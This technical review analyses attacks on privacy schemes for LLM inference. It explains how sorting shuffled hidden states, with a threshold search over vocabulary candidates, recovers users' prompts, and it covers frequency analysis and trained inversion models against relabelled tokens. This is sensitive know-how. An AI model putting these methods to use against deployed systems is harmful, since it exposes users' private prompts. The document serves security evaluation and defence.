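Thomas and colleagues repeated their 1,000-prompt test on the same layers of Gemma and Llama for each type of shuffle, tuning ε each time. *Vocabulary Matching Attack on Large Language Models Hidden States*, the guide to Pal, Thomas and colleagues' published code, gives the perfect decoding rates for all three types.

| Layer | Rows shuffled: Gemma | Rows shuffled: Llama | Entries shuffled: Gemma | Entries shuffled: Llama | Factorized-2D: Gemma | Factorized-2D: Llama |
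|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 98.4% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 99.5% | 97.8% |
| 11 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| 16 | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| 21 | 99.8% | 100% | 98.2% | 98.9% | 99.1% | 98.0% |
| 26 | 99.8% | 100% | 98.0% | 98.2% | 99.0% | 97.6% |

Shuffling the rows made almost no difference, and the attack failed on at most three prompts per thousand. Shuffling the entries caused up to 20 failures per thousand, mostly in the deeper layers. The worst result under factorized-2D was 24 failures per thousand, for Llama at layer 26. The guide's summary of these accuracies as "in excess of 99%" slightly overstates them, since 11 of the 36 are lower.

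Thomas and colleagues expected factorized-2D to be the hardest case, because the attack then needs hidden states that remain distinct after sorting and across all positions. The Llama results fit this at every layer. But at layers 21 and 26 of Gemma, the attack did slightly better against factorized-2D than against shuffled entries alone. The gap is only nine or ten prompts in a thousand, so chance or the separate tuning of the thresholds could explain it.

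If all the prompts were 50 tokens long and errors occurred independently, decoding 97.6% of them perfectly would correspond to roughly one error in 2,000 tokens. At that rate, about 61% of 1,000-token prompts would be recovered perfectly. Most of the others would contain only one or two errors, unless a wrong token caused errors in the tokens after it. Thomas and colleagues report that the attack still recovered much of the text when it failed to recover a prompt perfectly.

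The best threshold, ε, depended on the type of shuffle. For Llama at layer 26, it was 156 without a shuffle, 29.6 with shuffled rows, 9.8 with shuffled entries and 14 with both. Thomas and colleagues do not explain these patterns, but sorting accounts for some of the drop because it can only reduce distances. A stricter threshold may also help when each candidate has up to 50 rows to match.

Under every type of shuffle, Gemma's threshold roughly halved between layer 21 and its last layer, 26, while Llama's roughly tripled between layer 26 and its last layer, 32. An attacker therefore cannot simply reuse a threshold from another model or layer.

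### How long the attacks take

Thomas and colleagues also timed the attack on models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using 100-token prompts. They do not specify which type of shuffle, if any, they used in these runs. Each time below is an average over ten prompts.

| Model | Parameters | Vocabulary | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1 billion | 128,256 | 49 seconds |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 2 billion | 256,000 | 124 seconds |
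| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 billion | 128,256 | 69 seconds |
| Gemma-2-27B-IT, ε = 40 | 27 billion | 256,000 | 124 seconds |
| Gemma-2-27B-IT, ε = 30 | 27 billion | 256,000 | 304 seconds |

The attack's running time depended more on the size of the vocabulary and the choice of ε than on the number of parameters. The attack took longer on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma than on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, whose vocabulary is half as large. The larger of the two Llama models has eight times as many parameters as the smaller and the same vocabulary size, but the attack took only about 40% longer on it.

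Lowering the threshold ε from 40 to 30 made the attack on the largest Gemma model about two and a half times slower. Whenever the right token fails the stricter threshold, the program tries all 256,000 vocabulary entries instead of the usual hundred or so. A badly chosen threshold can add minutes to the attack, but the program can still find the right token.

### Which attack fits which scheme

The version of the attack for shuffled entries applies to STIP and Centaur, which both keep the rows in prompt order. Running candidates through the model is harder in these schemes because the server holds rearranged weights and may lack the embedding table, but Thomas and colleagues describe workarounds.

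PermLLM applies the factorized-2D permutation at softmax and layer normalisation. Thomas and colleagues conclude that any party receiving these values could use the combined attack, and Pal and colleagues write that the attack breaks PermLLM's method of revealing shuffled plaintext. But Zheng and colleagues give the shuffled values to the user, who wrote the prompt and learns nothing by recovering it. The attack does show that the shuffle would not hide the prompt from anyone else. Zheng and colleagues contrast PermLLM with an earlier protocol in which a third party had to take part in the live computation. If such a party received the shuffled values and had the model's weights, it could use the attack to recover the prompt.

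Thomas and colleagues tested the shuffles on their own, not complete deployments of the three schemes. The hidden states they used are close to what an attacker would see at layer normalisation, because Llama and Gemma normalise the output of one layer at the start of the next. At softmax, the attacker would see shuffled attention scores. An attacker could calculate those scores for each candidate too, but the reported success rates do not cover that case.

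Secret-sharing protocols also round numbers differently from ordinary software. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a random error of about 2^−18, or 0.000004, when a common framework reduces a product to its working precision. An attacker would have to tune ε for that arithmetic. But each error is small compared with the average difference of about 0.00007 per entry that the factorized-2D attack allowed for Llama after layer 1.

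### When any entry can move anywhere

At elementwise functions such as GeLU, PermLLM can move any entry of the matrix to any row and column. Thomas and colleagues have not demonstrated a successful attack on this unrestricted permutation. They did not need one for the three schemes, because at other steps all three expose rows whose entries are still together. But they note that someone could design a scheme that reveals shuffled values only at elementwise functions.

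The attacker cannot tell which d numbers form a row. In the toy example, an unrestricted permutation would leave a pool of eight numbers, and the attacker could look for the four that best fit each one-token candidate. Token a would still be 0.04 away, but b would move from 1.08 to 0.42 and c from 0.30 to 0.28, because the larger pool contains closer matches for them. A 50-token prompt with 4,096 hidden dimensions gives a pool of 204,800 numbers. Most entries of a wrong candidate would then probably have close matches by chance, and numerical noise could hide the remaining differences.

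The pool still depends on the prompt, so the attacker can check a guess at the whole text, as Zheng and colleagues noted. Free text has far too many possible wordings to try them all. But if the attacker knows that the prompt is a standard form and only the diagnosis varies, they may need to try only a few hundred prompts. Thomas and colleagues did not test whether changing one word would stand out from the noise in such a large pool.

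An unrestricted permutation also loses its advantage when the matrix has only one row. Li and colleagues point out that this is usual during text generation, when the model processes one new token at a time. The shuffle can then only rearrange the d entries of a single vector, which sorting handles.

Whether the attacker can recover the prompt this way depends on how the system processes it. If the system handles the prompt one token at a time, each row arrives separately, and the attacker can sort it and search as before. If the system handles the whole prompt at once, the first row to arrive separately belongs to the first generated token. That row depends on the entire prompt, so the attacker cannot use it to recover the prompt one token at a time. Li and colleagues' own attack instead extracts the model's weights, using inputs that the attacker chooses.

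Softmax and layer normalisation both need the entries of each row to stay together, so a scheme that relied only on unrestricted permutation would have to compute them some other way. Cryptography could do this, but shuffling only at GeLU would leave softmax under encryption, and softmax needs nearly four times as much communication as GeLU in the MPCFormer figures.

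## Why do shuffled hidden states still identify their tokens?

Shuffling a hidden state only reorders its values, so an attacker can identify the token by sorting those values and comparing them with the sorted hidden state of each candidate token. This works as long as no wrong candidate produces nearly the same sorted list.

### What a shuffle leaves unchanged

Shuffling a vector does not change any quantity that is independent of the order of its entries, such as their sum, the length of the vector, the largest and smallest entries, and the number of negative entries. The sorted list of entries determines all of these quantities, since two vectors have the same sorted list only if one is a shuffle of the other. The table gives four such statistics for tokens a, b and c in the toy model, and for the shuffled, slightly noisy vector that the attacker observed.

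| | Sum | Sum of squares | Largest entry | Smallest entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.20 | 1.02 | 0.90 | −0.20 |
| b | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.50 | −0.70 |
| c | 1.10 | 0.81 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| Observed | 1.20 | 0.99 | 0.88 | −0.20 |

Each column on its own identifies token a. A real vocabulary has too many tokens for one such number to tell them all apart, and some statistics are useless at certain steps. Layer normalisation, for example, gives every row the same mean and spread before it applies its learned weights. But rows with the same mean and spread can still have different sorted values, as (−1, −1, 2) and (−2, 1, 1) do.

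Identifying one token in Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary of 128,256 takes about 17 bits, because 2^17 is 131,072. Each of the model's hidden states has 4,096 entries of 16 bits, or 65,536 bits in total. Shuffling the entries can remove at most about 43,250 bits of information, because there are about 2^43250 possible orders. The shuffled values can therefore still carry more than 22,000 bits. Real hidden states use only a small part of that capacity, and numerical noise blurs the last digits, but the attacker needs only about 17 bits, less than a thousandth of the capacity.

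STIP, PermLLM and Centaur count the possible shuffles, but the attacker only has to tell the tokens apart, and can do so even when repeated values leave several shuffles equally possible. The letters R, A, M, H and C, for instance, have 120 possible orders, but someone who knows they spell a month has only twelve words to check, and only "March" fits. Without that clue, "charm" would fit too. The attacker also has a short list of candidates, and compares thousands of finely graded values rather than five letters, so two candidates are much less likely to contain the same values in a different order.

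The same token has different hidden states in different contexts. Luo and colleagues described this variation as noise and gave it as another reason to expect shuffling to protect the prompt, since an attacker could not undo the shuffle like a simple cipher in which each token always produces the same pattern. In vocabulary matching, however, the attacker has already recovered the preceding text and runs every candidate token in that same context.

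### How different must the candidates be?

The non-collision requirement becomes stricter as the shuffle hides more. In the table below, p is the text recovered so far, and h(p, v) is the hidden state of candidate token v after that text.

| What the attacker sees | What the attacker must be able to tell apart |
|---|---|
| Rows and entries in order | h(p, v) for different tokens v |
| Rows shuffled | h(p, v) for different tokens v, and h(p, v) from the rows of later positions |
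| Entries shuffled | Sorted h(p, v) for different tokens v |
| Both shuffled (factorized-2D) | Sorted h(p, v) for different tokens v, and sorted h(p, v) from the sorted rows of later positions |

Later positions matter because the token being tested can also appear there. If the attacker tests "has" as the first word of "The patient has diabetes", the resulting hidden state must not match that of the third word, where "has" follows "The patient". Luo, Yu and Xiao found that a hidden state depends mostly on its own token, which suggests that hidden states of the same token in different contexts are among the hardest to tell apart.

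Because of numerical noise, each requirement must hold with some margin. For unshuffled states, the nearest candidate is the right one if the noise is less than half the smallest gap between candidates. The same rule holds after sorting, because sorting never moves the observed row further from the right candidate, but sorting can make the gaps smaller. In the toy example, the noise adds up to 0.04, which is less than half the smallest gap after sorting, 0.30.

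### The evidence for non-collision

Thomas and colleagues take the attack's success rate of at least 97.6% under every type of shuffle as strong evidence of non-collision. This evidence is partly indirect. For a 50-token prompt under the factorized-2D permutation, a complete search of Llama's vocabulary would compare about 164 million pairs of candidates and rows. The program makes less than a thousandth of those comparisons because it tries likely tokens first and usually stops after about 100 candidates. The results therefore show that likely alternatives rarely match by mistake, which is enough for this attack to work, but they don't measure how close the rest of the vocabulary comes to matching.

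Thomas and colleagues also examined the embedding tables of Gemma, Llama and Mistral models and found that every row remained unique after sorting, which means that no two tokens in a model have starting vectors that are shuffles of each other. STIP shuffles these vectors without adding rounding errors, so anyone with the table could tell the tokens apart at that point. Deeper in the model, the sorted values must also differ by more than the noise.

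The best threshold ε gives a rough idea of the noise at each depth.

| Layer | Entries shuffled: Gemma | Entries shuffled: Llama | Factorized-2D: Gemma | Factorized-2D: Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 0.5 | 21 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 25 | 3.5 | 26 | 3 |
| 11 | 45 | 3.7 | 47 | 9 |
| 16 | 73 | 5.2 | 69 | 9 |
| 21 | 118 | 6.3 | 118 | 14 |
| 26 | 61 | 9.8 | 51 | 14 |
| 32 | – | 30 | – | 45 |

With shuffled entries, Llama's threshold grew 60-fold between the first layer and the last. The attack's success rate fell only slightly, so the gaps between candidates must have grown too. If the gaps had stayed the same while the noise grew this much, the attack would probably have failed in deep layers.

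Nikolaou and colleagues measured the gaps between hidden states directly, although they did not sort the states. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, recorded the hidden state of each prompt's last token, and compared about 5 billion pairs. For Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest straight-line distance between two states was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle of the model and 0.620 after the last layer. In GPT-2 Small, the smallest distance grew with prompt length and then levelled off, so longer prompts did not become harder to tell apart.

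No pair came within 0.000001, the collision limit Nikolaou and colleagues chose, but an attacker has to allow for much larger differences. Over 4,096 entries, a straight-line distance of 0.001 corresponds to an L1 distance of at most 0.064. Thomas and colleagues used a threshold of 0.6, about ten times as large, for unshuffled states after layer 1 of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so their program would accept one member of this closest pair as a match for the other. However, these two prompts may well end in the same token after slightly different text, whereas vocabulary matching compares different tokens after the same text.

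Nikolaou and colleagues also ran a test that more closely resembles the attack. They took the ten prompts whose hidden states were nearest to each other, added every token in the vocabulary to the end of each one, and compared the resulting hidden states. They found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs in Gemma-3-1B, and none in GPT-2 Small.

### Are language models injective?

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that, with probability one, a language model with a causal mask is injective, meaning that different prompts give different hidden states at their last tokens. The proof assumes that the model is initialized randomly and trained by gradient descent for a finite number of steps, and that its components are real-analytic, a strong smoothness condition that polynomials, exponentials and GeLU all satisfy.

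The proof treats the squared distance between two different prompts' hidden states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that random weights have probability zero of falling in. For example, a polynomial in one variable that isn't zero everywhere has finitely many roots, so a random number between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being a root.

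The distance is nonzero for some choices of weights, such as one that makes the last position attend almost entirely to the token where the two prompts first differ. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the result holds for all pairs at once. Training preserves the result because a gradient step can distort the space of weights but cannot collapse a region with volume into a set with zero volume.

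Someone could still deliberately build a model with collisions, for instance by giving two tokens the same starting vector. Rounding the weights to a few bits also breaks the proof's assumptions. But when Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of three models to eight or four bits, the smallest distance grew by a factor of 1.5 to 5.2.

A transformer can be injective on real tokens even though parts of it discard information. Layer normalisation, for example, turns (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) into almost exactly the same vector. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that language models are invertible only for a restricted set of inputs. Vocabulary matching stays within such a set because it tests only real tokens. An attacker who searches over arbitrary input vectors might find one that reproduces the hidden states but doesn't resemble the original input.

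Injectivity does not guarantee that hidden states remain distinct after sorting. For example, two prompts could have the states (0.9, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.9), which become identical when sorted. A similar proof could probably rule this out by replacing the distance with a statistic that ignores order, such as the sum of the entries. The difference between the two prompts' sums is also a real-analytic function of the weights. If it is nonzero for even one choice of weights, random weights will almost surely give the prompts states that are not shuffles of each other.

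Even that theorem would only rule out exact matches. It would not guarantee that sorted states differ by more than the numerical noise, and the main evidence that they do is still the success of the attack.

### The distance-correlation argument

The STIP and Centaur papers also cite a statistical argument for the security of shuffled hidden states. It comes from *Towards Secure and Practical Machine Learning via Secret Sharing and Random Permutation* (2021), in which Zheng, Chen and colleagues used shuffles to train and run simple neural networks. Three of the four researchers later helped design PermLLM.

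They measured leakage by distance correlation, which compares the distances among a set of inputs with the distances among the vectors that a server sees for them. The distance correlation is high if inputs that are far apart tend to produce vectors that are far apart. It is 0 if the inputs and vectors are independent and 1 if all the distances are proportional.

In the inequality below, x is an input vector with d entries, W_A is a random d by d matrix, W_B is a random matrix with a single column, and π is a random shuffle. E is the average over these random choices.

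E[Discorr(x, xW_Aπ)] ≤ E[Discorr(x, xW_B)]

The inequality compares the shuffled output of a linear layer (left) with the output of a linear layer that compresses the input to a single number (right). According to the inequality, the shuffled vector has, on average, no more distance correlation with the input than the single number does. Luo and colleagues concluded that shuffled hidden states leak less than a reduction to one dimension, which they say earlier work had shown to protect privacy in practice.

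To derive the inequality, Zheng and colleagues split a shuffled vector into the average of its entries and a remainder. The shuffle makes the remainder's direction nearly random but doesn't change its sorted entries, which still depend on the input and are all an attacker needs. Because the direction is nearly random, Zheng and colleagues assumed that the whole remainder was nearly independent of the input, which would leave only the average, a single number, to identify it. They therefore wrote the inequality as approximate, whereas Luo and colleagues state it as exact for any vector.

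In simulations for their 2021 paper, Zheng and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of 100 entries each from each of four distributions. In the case where a linear layer alone gave the highest distance correlation, shuffling reduced the correlation to below 0.1. But anyone who had the samples and the layer's matrix could still transform each sample, sort the result and match it to the right shuffled vector.

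Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that a shuffle preserves the set of values. They relied on shuffling a whole batch of samples together, which makes it hard to tell which values belong to which sample. Shuffling across samples works for elementwise functions, such as those in their networks, but not for softmax or layer normalisation.

The inequality also depends on a fresh shuffle for each vector, but STIP and Centaur use the same hidden-dimension shuffle for every row of a prompt. Reordering two vectors in the same way does not change the distance between them. For example, (1, 5) and (4, 1) are 5 apart, and they are still 5 apart after their coordinates are swapped to give (5, 1) and (1, 4). A shared shuffle therefore leaves the distance correlation unchanged.

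Thomas and colleagues raised three objections, one of which was that even a single number might reveal the input, because a randomly weighted sum of a hidden state's entries usually differs between two states that are far apart. For states with 4,096 entries and normally distributed weights with a standard deviation of 1, they proved that the two sums differ by at least 1/64 of the L1 distance between the states with a probability of at least 32%. The guaranteed probability falls to about 5% for a difference of at least 1/32 of that distance.

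These guarantees cover only one pair of states, while an attacker has to separate the right token from many others. Larger weights would spread the sums further apart but also magnify any noise in the hidden states. A single 16-bit number also has only 65,536 possible values, too few to give each of Llama's 128,256 tokens its own. The attacker would need more precision, or a language model to choose among the tokens that fit. Thomas and colleagues call such an attack plausible, but they did not test it.

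Accurate reconstruction is also possible when distance correlation is low. Thomas and colleagues call a quantity δ-reconstructible from another if someone who sees the second can almost always guess the first to within δ. In their example, Y is a random number between −δ and δ with a distribution symmetric around zero, and the observer sees only |Y|. The distance correlation between Y and |Y| is below 0.841, but Y is δ-reconstructible from |Y|. In their comparison case, two normally distributed numbers with an ordinary correlation above 0.945 have a distance correlation above 0.841, but neither is δ-reconstructible from the other.

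The example is valid but proves little about transformers. Y is always within δ of zero, so an observer can guess zero without looking at |Y|. An attacker recovering a prompt must instead use the observed values to choose among distinct tokens. The simulated samples from 2021 are a better counterexample, because sorting would identify each of them despite the low distance correlation. Thomas and colleagues also note that the inequality describes an average over random matrices, so it may not hold for a particular model's weights.

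Their remaining objection is that tokens in a transformer are not independent. The inequality covers one vector passing through one linear layer, while attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each row. A security proof would have to cover whole N by d matrices and the other parts of the model. The dependence between tokens lets the attacker recover a prompt one token at a time. Luo and colleagues concede that random permutation cannot directly achieve theoretical security, and they rely mainly on experiments in which existing attacks failed.

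## When does frequency analysis reveal the tokens?

An attacker who does not know which token each number or vector stands for cannot run vocabulary matching directly. But if each token is always replaced by the same number or vector, the attacker can count how often each replacement occurs and compare the counts with token frequencies in ordinary text. This method, called frequency analysis, breaks letter ciphers easily. In published tests against tokens, it has recovered very little, but those tests left out some of the attacker's best options.

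### From letters to tokens

A substitution cipher consistently replaces each letter with another. The English alphabet allows 26! (about 4 × 10^26) keys, but a codebreaker does not need to try them all. E makes up about 12% of ordinary English, so if the cipher turns E into Q, Q will probably be the most common letter in a long message. *Can Sequence-to-Sequence Models Crack Substitution Ciphers?* (Aldarrab and May, 2020) traces this method, frequency analysis, to the ninth-century scholar Al-Kindi. The method works because letters and combinations of letters have roughly the same frequencies in any sample of a language.

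A vocabulary permutation is a substitution cipher with tokens in place of letters. The user's software replaces each token with another according to a secret, fixed mapping. In a toy example from *AlienLM* (Kim and Kang, 2026), "come here" becomes "world cup". Lin, Zhang and colleagues use a vocabulary permutation in AloePri, a system that also disguises the model's weights (*Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation*, 2026). They acknowledge that the relabelled text is a substitution cipher and keeps the original token frequencies. Thomas and colleagues argue that hiding the tokenizer, which turns text into token numbers, is also only a substitution cipher, but they did not test an attack on one.

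Shuffled vectors can also work like cipher symbols. In STIP, every "has" reaches the server as the same shuffled starting vector until the developer changes the shuffle, provided the model has not yet added position information. The published version of STIP multiplies each vector by a random number, but this keeps the proportions between its entries, so the server could still recognise a repeated token. A server that stored every distinct vector would gradually collect the embedding table without the token labels, and could use frequency analysis to work out some of those labels.

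### An example with nine tokens

Suppose a user sends the following text, with one token for each word and full stop, and no difference between capital and small letters:

The patient has a fever. The patient has a cough. The doctor saw the patient.

The server receives 18 shuffled vectors and groups the identical ones. It finds nine different vectors and numbers them in order of appearance:

v1 v2 v3 v4 v5 v6 v1 v2 v3 v4 v7 v6 v1 v8 v9 v1 v2 v6

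The observer also has a public collection of clinic notes. Its five most common tokens are, in order, "the", the full stop, "patient", "a" and "has".

| Vectors | Times seen | Candidates from the public ranking | True tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 4 | the | the |
| v2, v6 | 3 each | full stop, patient | patient, full stop |
| v3, v4 | 2 each | a, has | has, a |
| v5, v7, v8, v9 | 1 each | thousands of rarer tokens | fever, cough, doctor, saw |

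Counting identifies only v1 with any confidence. Even if the observer knew which nine tokens the text contained, the ties would leave 2 × 2 × 24 = 96 ways to assign them.

Word order resolves some of the ties. The vector v6 ends the text and twice comes just before "the", so it is probably the full stop, which makes v2 "patient". The vector v3 always comes just before v4, and "has a" is much more common than "a has", so v3 is probably "has" and v4 "a". The observer can now read "the patient has a" twice, but the most important words, "fever" and "cough", are still hidden.

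The choice of public text also matters. An observer who used token frequencies from news articles to identify tokens in clinic notes would mislabel "patient", which is common in the notes but not in news.

### How much text does counting need?

Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the token ranked r occurs about 1/r times as often as the commonest token. If the commonest token makes up a share C of the text, then in T tokens of text the token ranked r should appear about CT/r times. The next token in the ranking should appear about CT/r² fewer times. But counts vary by chance, typically by about the square root of the expected count, or √(CT/r). Counting can separate neighbouring ranks only while the gap is larger than this variation, which requires

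r³ < CT.

For a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, Zipf's law gives C ≈ 0.081. The table shows how many token ranks an observer could separate at this value, and what share of the text those tokens would make up.

| Relabelled text observed | Ranks that counting can separate | Share of running text |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | about 4 | 17% |
| 1 million tokens | about 43 | 35% |
| 1 billion tokens | about 430 | 54% |

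Separating ten times as many ranks takes a thousand times as much text. To separate the whole vocabulary, the observer would need about 2.6 × 10^16 tokens, far more than anyone has used to train a language model. Real frequencies do not follow Zipf's law exactly, and some tokens stand out more than this estimate suggests. But the frequency of rare tokens depends heavily on the subject. The name of an unusual drug might appear every day in one hospital's prompts and almost never in the public text.

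Kim and Kang give a similar reason for the difference between letters and tokens. The five most common letters make up more than 40% of English text, whereas a vocabulary has a few very common tokens and many others with nearly equal frequencies.

### When the same token gives different vectors

Inside the model, attention mixes earlier tokens into each hidden state, so the observer can no longer group identical vectors but can try grouping similar ones. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In the toy model with tokens a, b and c, the hidden state of b after a has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the state of b at the start of a prompt, but 0.41 with the state of a. Shuffling every row in the same way does not change these figures. Grouping should work best where a hidden state depends mostly on its own token, as Luo, Yu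 and Xiao found after the first layer. Where context has more influence, the groups may overlap.

A fresh shuffle for each row or prompt makes cosine similarity useless, because matching entries are no longer in the same positions. Sorting each vector's entries removes the effect of the shuffle, so the observer can still count how often a starting vector occurs. For deeper hidden states, the sorted lists for the same token would be similar rather than identical.

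Sorting does not help against a fresh vocabulary permutation, because the labels have changed and the observer has to start counting again. But the operator must also change the model to match the new labels, which takes time. Lin and colleagues needed about eight hours to prepare a 671-billion-parameter model for AloePri. AlienLM requires up to 12 hours of retraining for a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. An operator is therefore likely to use one mapping for many prompts.

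### The test against Centaur

Luo and colleagues argue that frequency analysis fails against Centaur's shuffled values because a model's vocabulary has more than 10,000 tokens, compared with the alphabet's 26 letters, and because context changes each token's hidden state.

They tested an attack that groups similar hidden states, identifies the most frequent tokens, and uses those tokens to search for the shuffle. Their experiment skipped the frequency count and assumed that the attacker already knew which shuffled states belonged to the most common token, or to the five most common, and had examples of the same tokens from other text. They then searched for the shuffle that made the two sets most similar, trying both a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly changes and recombines its best guesses, and a gradient-based search.

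The table shows how closely the recovered text matched the original. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, and a perfect match scores 100%. In the last two rows, Luo and colleagues guided the search with information that no attacker would have.

| What guided the search | ROUGE-L, genetic algorithm | ROUGE-L, gradient-based search |
|---|---|---|
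| The commonest token | 8.23% | 7.85% |
| The five commonest tokens | 14.54% | 9.87% |
| The true distance from the correct shuffle | 11.45% | – |
| The true ROUGE-L score of the recovered text | 28.41% | 18.23% |

Luo and colleagues conclude from their experiment that the shuffle is hard to crack, but the experiment is weak evidence about how much information the frequencies contain. Their programs did badly even when given the true score of every guess, so the search was at least partly at fault. The genetic algorithm even did better when given five common tokens than when given its true distance from the answer. The experiment also requires the attacker to recover the shuffle, which vocabulary matching avoids by sorting.

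Luo and colleagues also considered applying frequency analysis to the hidden dimensions. If one dimension usually held large values and another small ones, an attacker could tell them apart after a shuffle. They compared the dimensions' distributions using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The average divergences were between 0.044 and 0.061 for BERT-large and GPT-2 Large, and classifiers trained to tell the dimensions apart failed. But a few dimensions could be unusual even when the average is low, and an attacker can measure small differences more accurately if the same shuffle is used for many tokens.

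### Tests on relabelled text

Kim and Kang designed AlienLM for commercial models users can reach only through a provider's interface. The user relabels the tokens in a set of training examples, has the provider fine-tune the model on them, and then exchanges only relabelled text with it. In a frequency test, an observer counted how often each token appeared in relabelled prompts and responses and matched the counts to those in public text. This recovered fewer than 0.01% of the tokens.

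That percentage counts each distinct token once, no matter how often it appears. The twelve most common tokens are only 0.009% of a 128,256-token vocabulary, but under Zipf's law they make up about a quarter of running text. An observer could therefore recover a sizeable part of the text and still score below 0.01%. Most of the recovered text would be punctuation and words such as "the" and "of", which reveal little about the subject.

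The score also doesn't count near misses. AlienLM swaps tokens that have similar embeddings, because this makes the new language easier for the model to learn. In one of Kim and Kang's examples, a request that begins "Please rotate the AWS access key" becomes "Bitte Rotation a Laws accessibility keyValue". "Bitte" is German for "please", and a reader could guess much of the rest without frequency analysis.

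Lin and colleagues tested two attacks on AloePri, using Chinese medical questions and answers as the private text. In the simpler attack, the attacker matched relabelled tokens to public tokens with similar frequencies. The second attack used a trained decipherer based on Aldarrab and May's work. It replaces each symbol with its frequency rank, so the most common symbol gets the same number whatever the key, and a neural network then translates the ranks into text.

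The attacker had three kinds of public text. For frequency matching, the table shows how often the true token was among the 10 or 100 closest candidates. For the decipherer, it gives the BLEU-4 score, from 0 to 100, which measures how many runs of up to four words in the recovered text also appear in the original.

| Attacker's public text | True token in top 10 | True token in top 100 | Decipherer's BLEU-4 |
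|---|---|---|---|
| General Chinese text | 0.14% | 1.01% | 0.01 |
| Other medical conversations | 0.43% | 3.83% | 0.55 |
| Another part of the same collection | 3.19% | 16.51% | 2.10 |

Even with text from the same collection, the decipherer produced nothing readable. Kim and Kang put the BLEU score needed for basic comprehension at 25 to 40. Frequency matching did better, but placing the correct token among 100 candidates does not identify it. Lin and colleagues do not report how often the first choice was right, or how much relabelled text the attacker observed. Without knowing the amount of text, readers cannot judge from the recovery rates how safe the mapping would be after months of use.

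### What could make the attack stronger?

Public text that resembles the private text helps. In Lin and colleagues' test, public text from the same collection as the private text gave a top-100 rate about 16 times as high as general text did. More traffic should help too, although the estimate from Zipf's law suggests that counting alone would improve recovery slowly. None of the three groups measured how recovery changes as the observer collects more relabelled text.

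Word order could add much more information than token counts. *Lexinvariant Language Models* (2023) describes a model that receives new random vectors for its characters with every text, so it must infer from context which character is which. The paper reports that a small network reading this model's hidden states recovered the keys of letter-substitution ciphers with high accuracy. But the model worked with only 128 characters. In a short text, letters recur often, while most tokens appear only once or twice. This may also explain why the decipherer did so badly on AloePri.

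Without special training, language models have had less success. *Rashid* (2026) reports that models given a few examples could not undo a substitution cipher for an unfamiliar language, even with explicit instructions. It leaves open whether training and more data would change this.

Kim and Kang tested an attack that uses word order and leaked text. They gave the observer up to 1,000 messages in both original and relabelled form. Each pair directly reveals the mapping for the tokens it contains, because the relabelling works token by token. The observer then used runs of two to four tokens to guess the rest, assuming that an unknown token that often appears beside a known one matches a word that does the same in public text. Token accuracy never exceeded 0.22%, and the attack recovered none of the remaining mapping.

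However, the observer had already learned 19,673 tokens from the leaked messages. That is less than 16% of the vocabulary, but it probably includes most of the tokens in everyday text, so the observer might be able to read much of an ordinary message without further guesses.

In another version, the observer pooled leaks from several users with the same mapping and kept only correspondences that appeared consistently. Accuracy was 6.05% with 1,000 pairs, 4.77% with 5,000 and 2.15% with 10,000. Kim and Kang's headline figure of under 0.22% does not include these results. A good attack should not become less accurate with more information, so a better method could probably recover more.

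An observer could also exploit how AlienLM builds its mapping. AlienLM swaps tokens in pairs, usually choosing a token's partner from the 100 tokens whose embeddings are most similar to its own in an open-weight model. Someone who knew the method and the model could reduce the candidates for most tokens from over 100,000 to perhaps a couple of hundred, then use frequency and word order to choose among them. Each correct guess would reveal two tokens. Kim and Kang tried to match tokens by their embeddings, using the fine-tuned model's weights but not token frequencies, and got 0.11% right.

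The training examples may be a greater weakness. The provider receives all 450,000 of them in relabelled form, about 279 million tokens, and Kim and Kang took them from Magpie, a public collection. A provider that recognised the source could count each token in the original examples and look for the same totals in the relabelled ones. The totals would match exactly, so any token with a unique total would be identifiable at once. The lengths of the examples and the positions of repeated tokens could then help the provider pair each relabelled example with its original. Kim and Kang ran their frequency test on separate prompts and responses, so it did not cover this attack.

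## Can a trained model undo the obfuscation?

An attacker can also train a neural network to recover obfuscated text. Frequency analysis relies mainly on token counts, but a network can also use the numbers inside each vector and the surrounding words. Trained networks have recovered most of the tokens hidden by several obfuscation schemes, but nobody appears to have shown that a network can undo a hidden-dimension permutation. Those schemes change the numbers in a vector, or the token it stands for, but leave the numbers in their original order.

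### Training on a made-up secret

An inversion model learns from examples in which the attacker knows both the obfuscated vectors and the original tokens. An attacker who cannot send prompts through the victim's system can make such examples at home:

1. Obfuscate some public text using the same method as the victim.
2. Train a network to predict the original tokens from the obfuscated vectors.
3. Run the network on the vectors that the victim sent.

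Training a model to undo the obfuscation is difficult because the method includes a secret, such as a shuffle. The attacker has to make one up, and it will almost certainly differ from the victim's.

Suppose the attacker's shuffle reverses each vector in the toy model with tokens a, b and c. The training examples are (0.1, 0.4, −0.2, 0.9) for a, (0.2, −0.7, 0.5, 0.3) for b and (0.0, 0.4, −0.1, 0.8) for c. The victim used a different shuffle, so token a arrives as (0.11, 0.88, 0.41, −0.20). This vector is 2.20 away from the example for a, 2.26 from b and 2.10 from c, so a model that chooses the nearest example would choose c. Training on more reversed examples would not correct this mistake.

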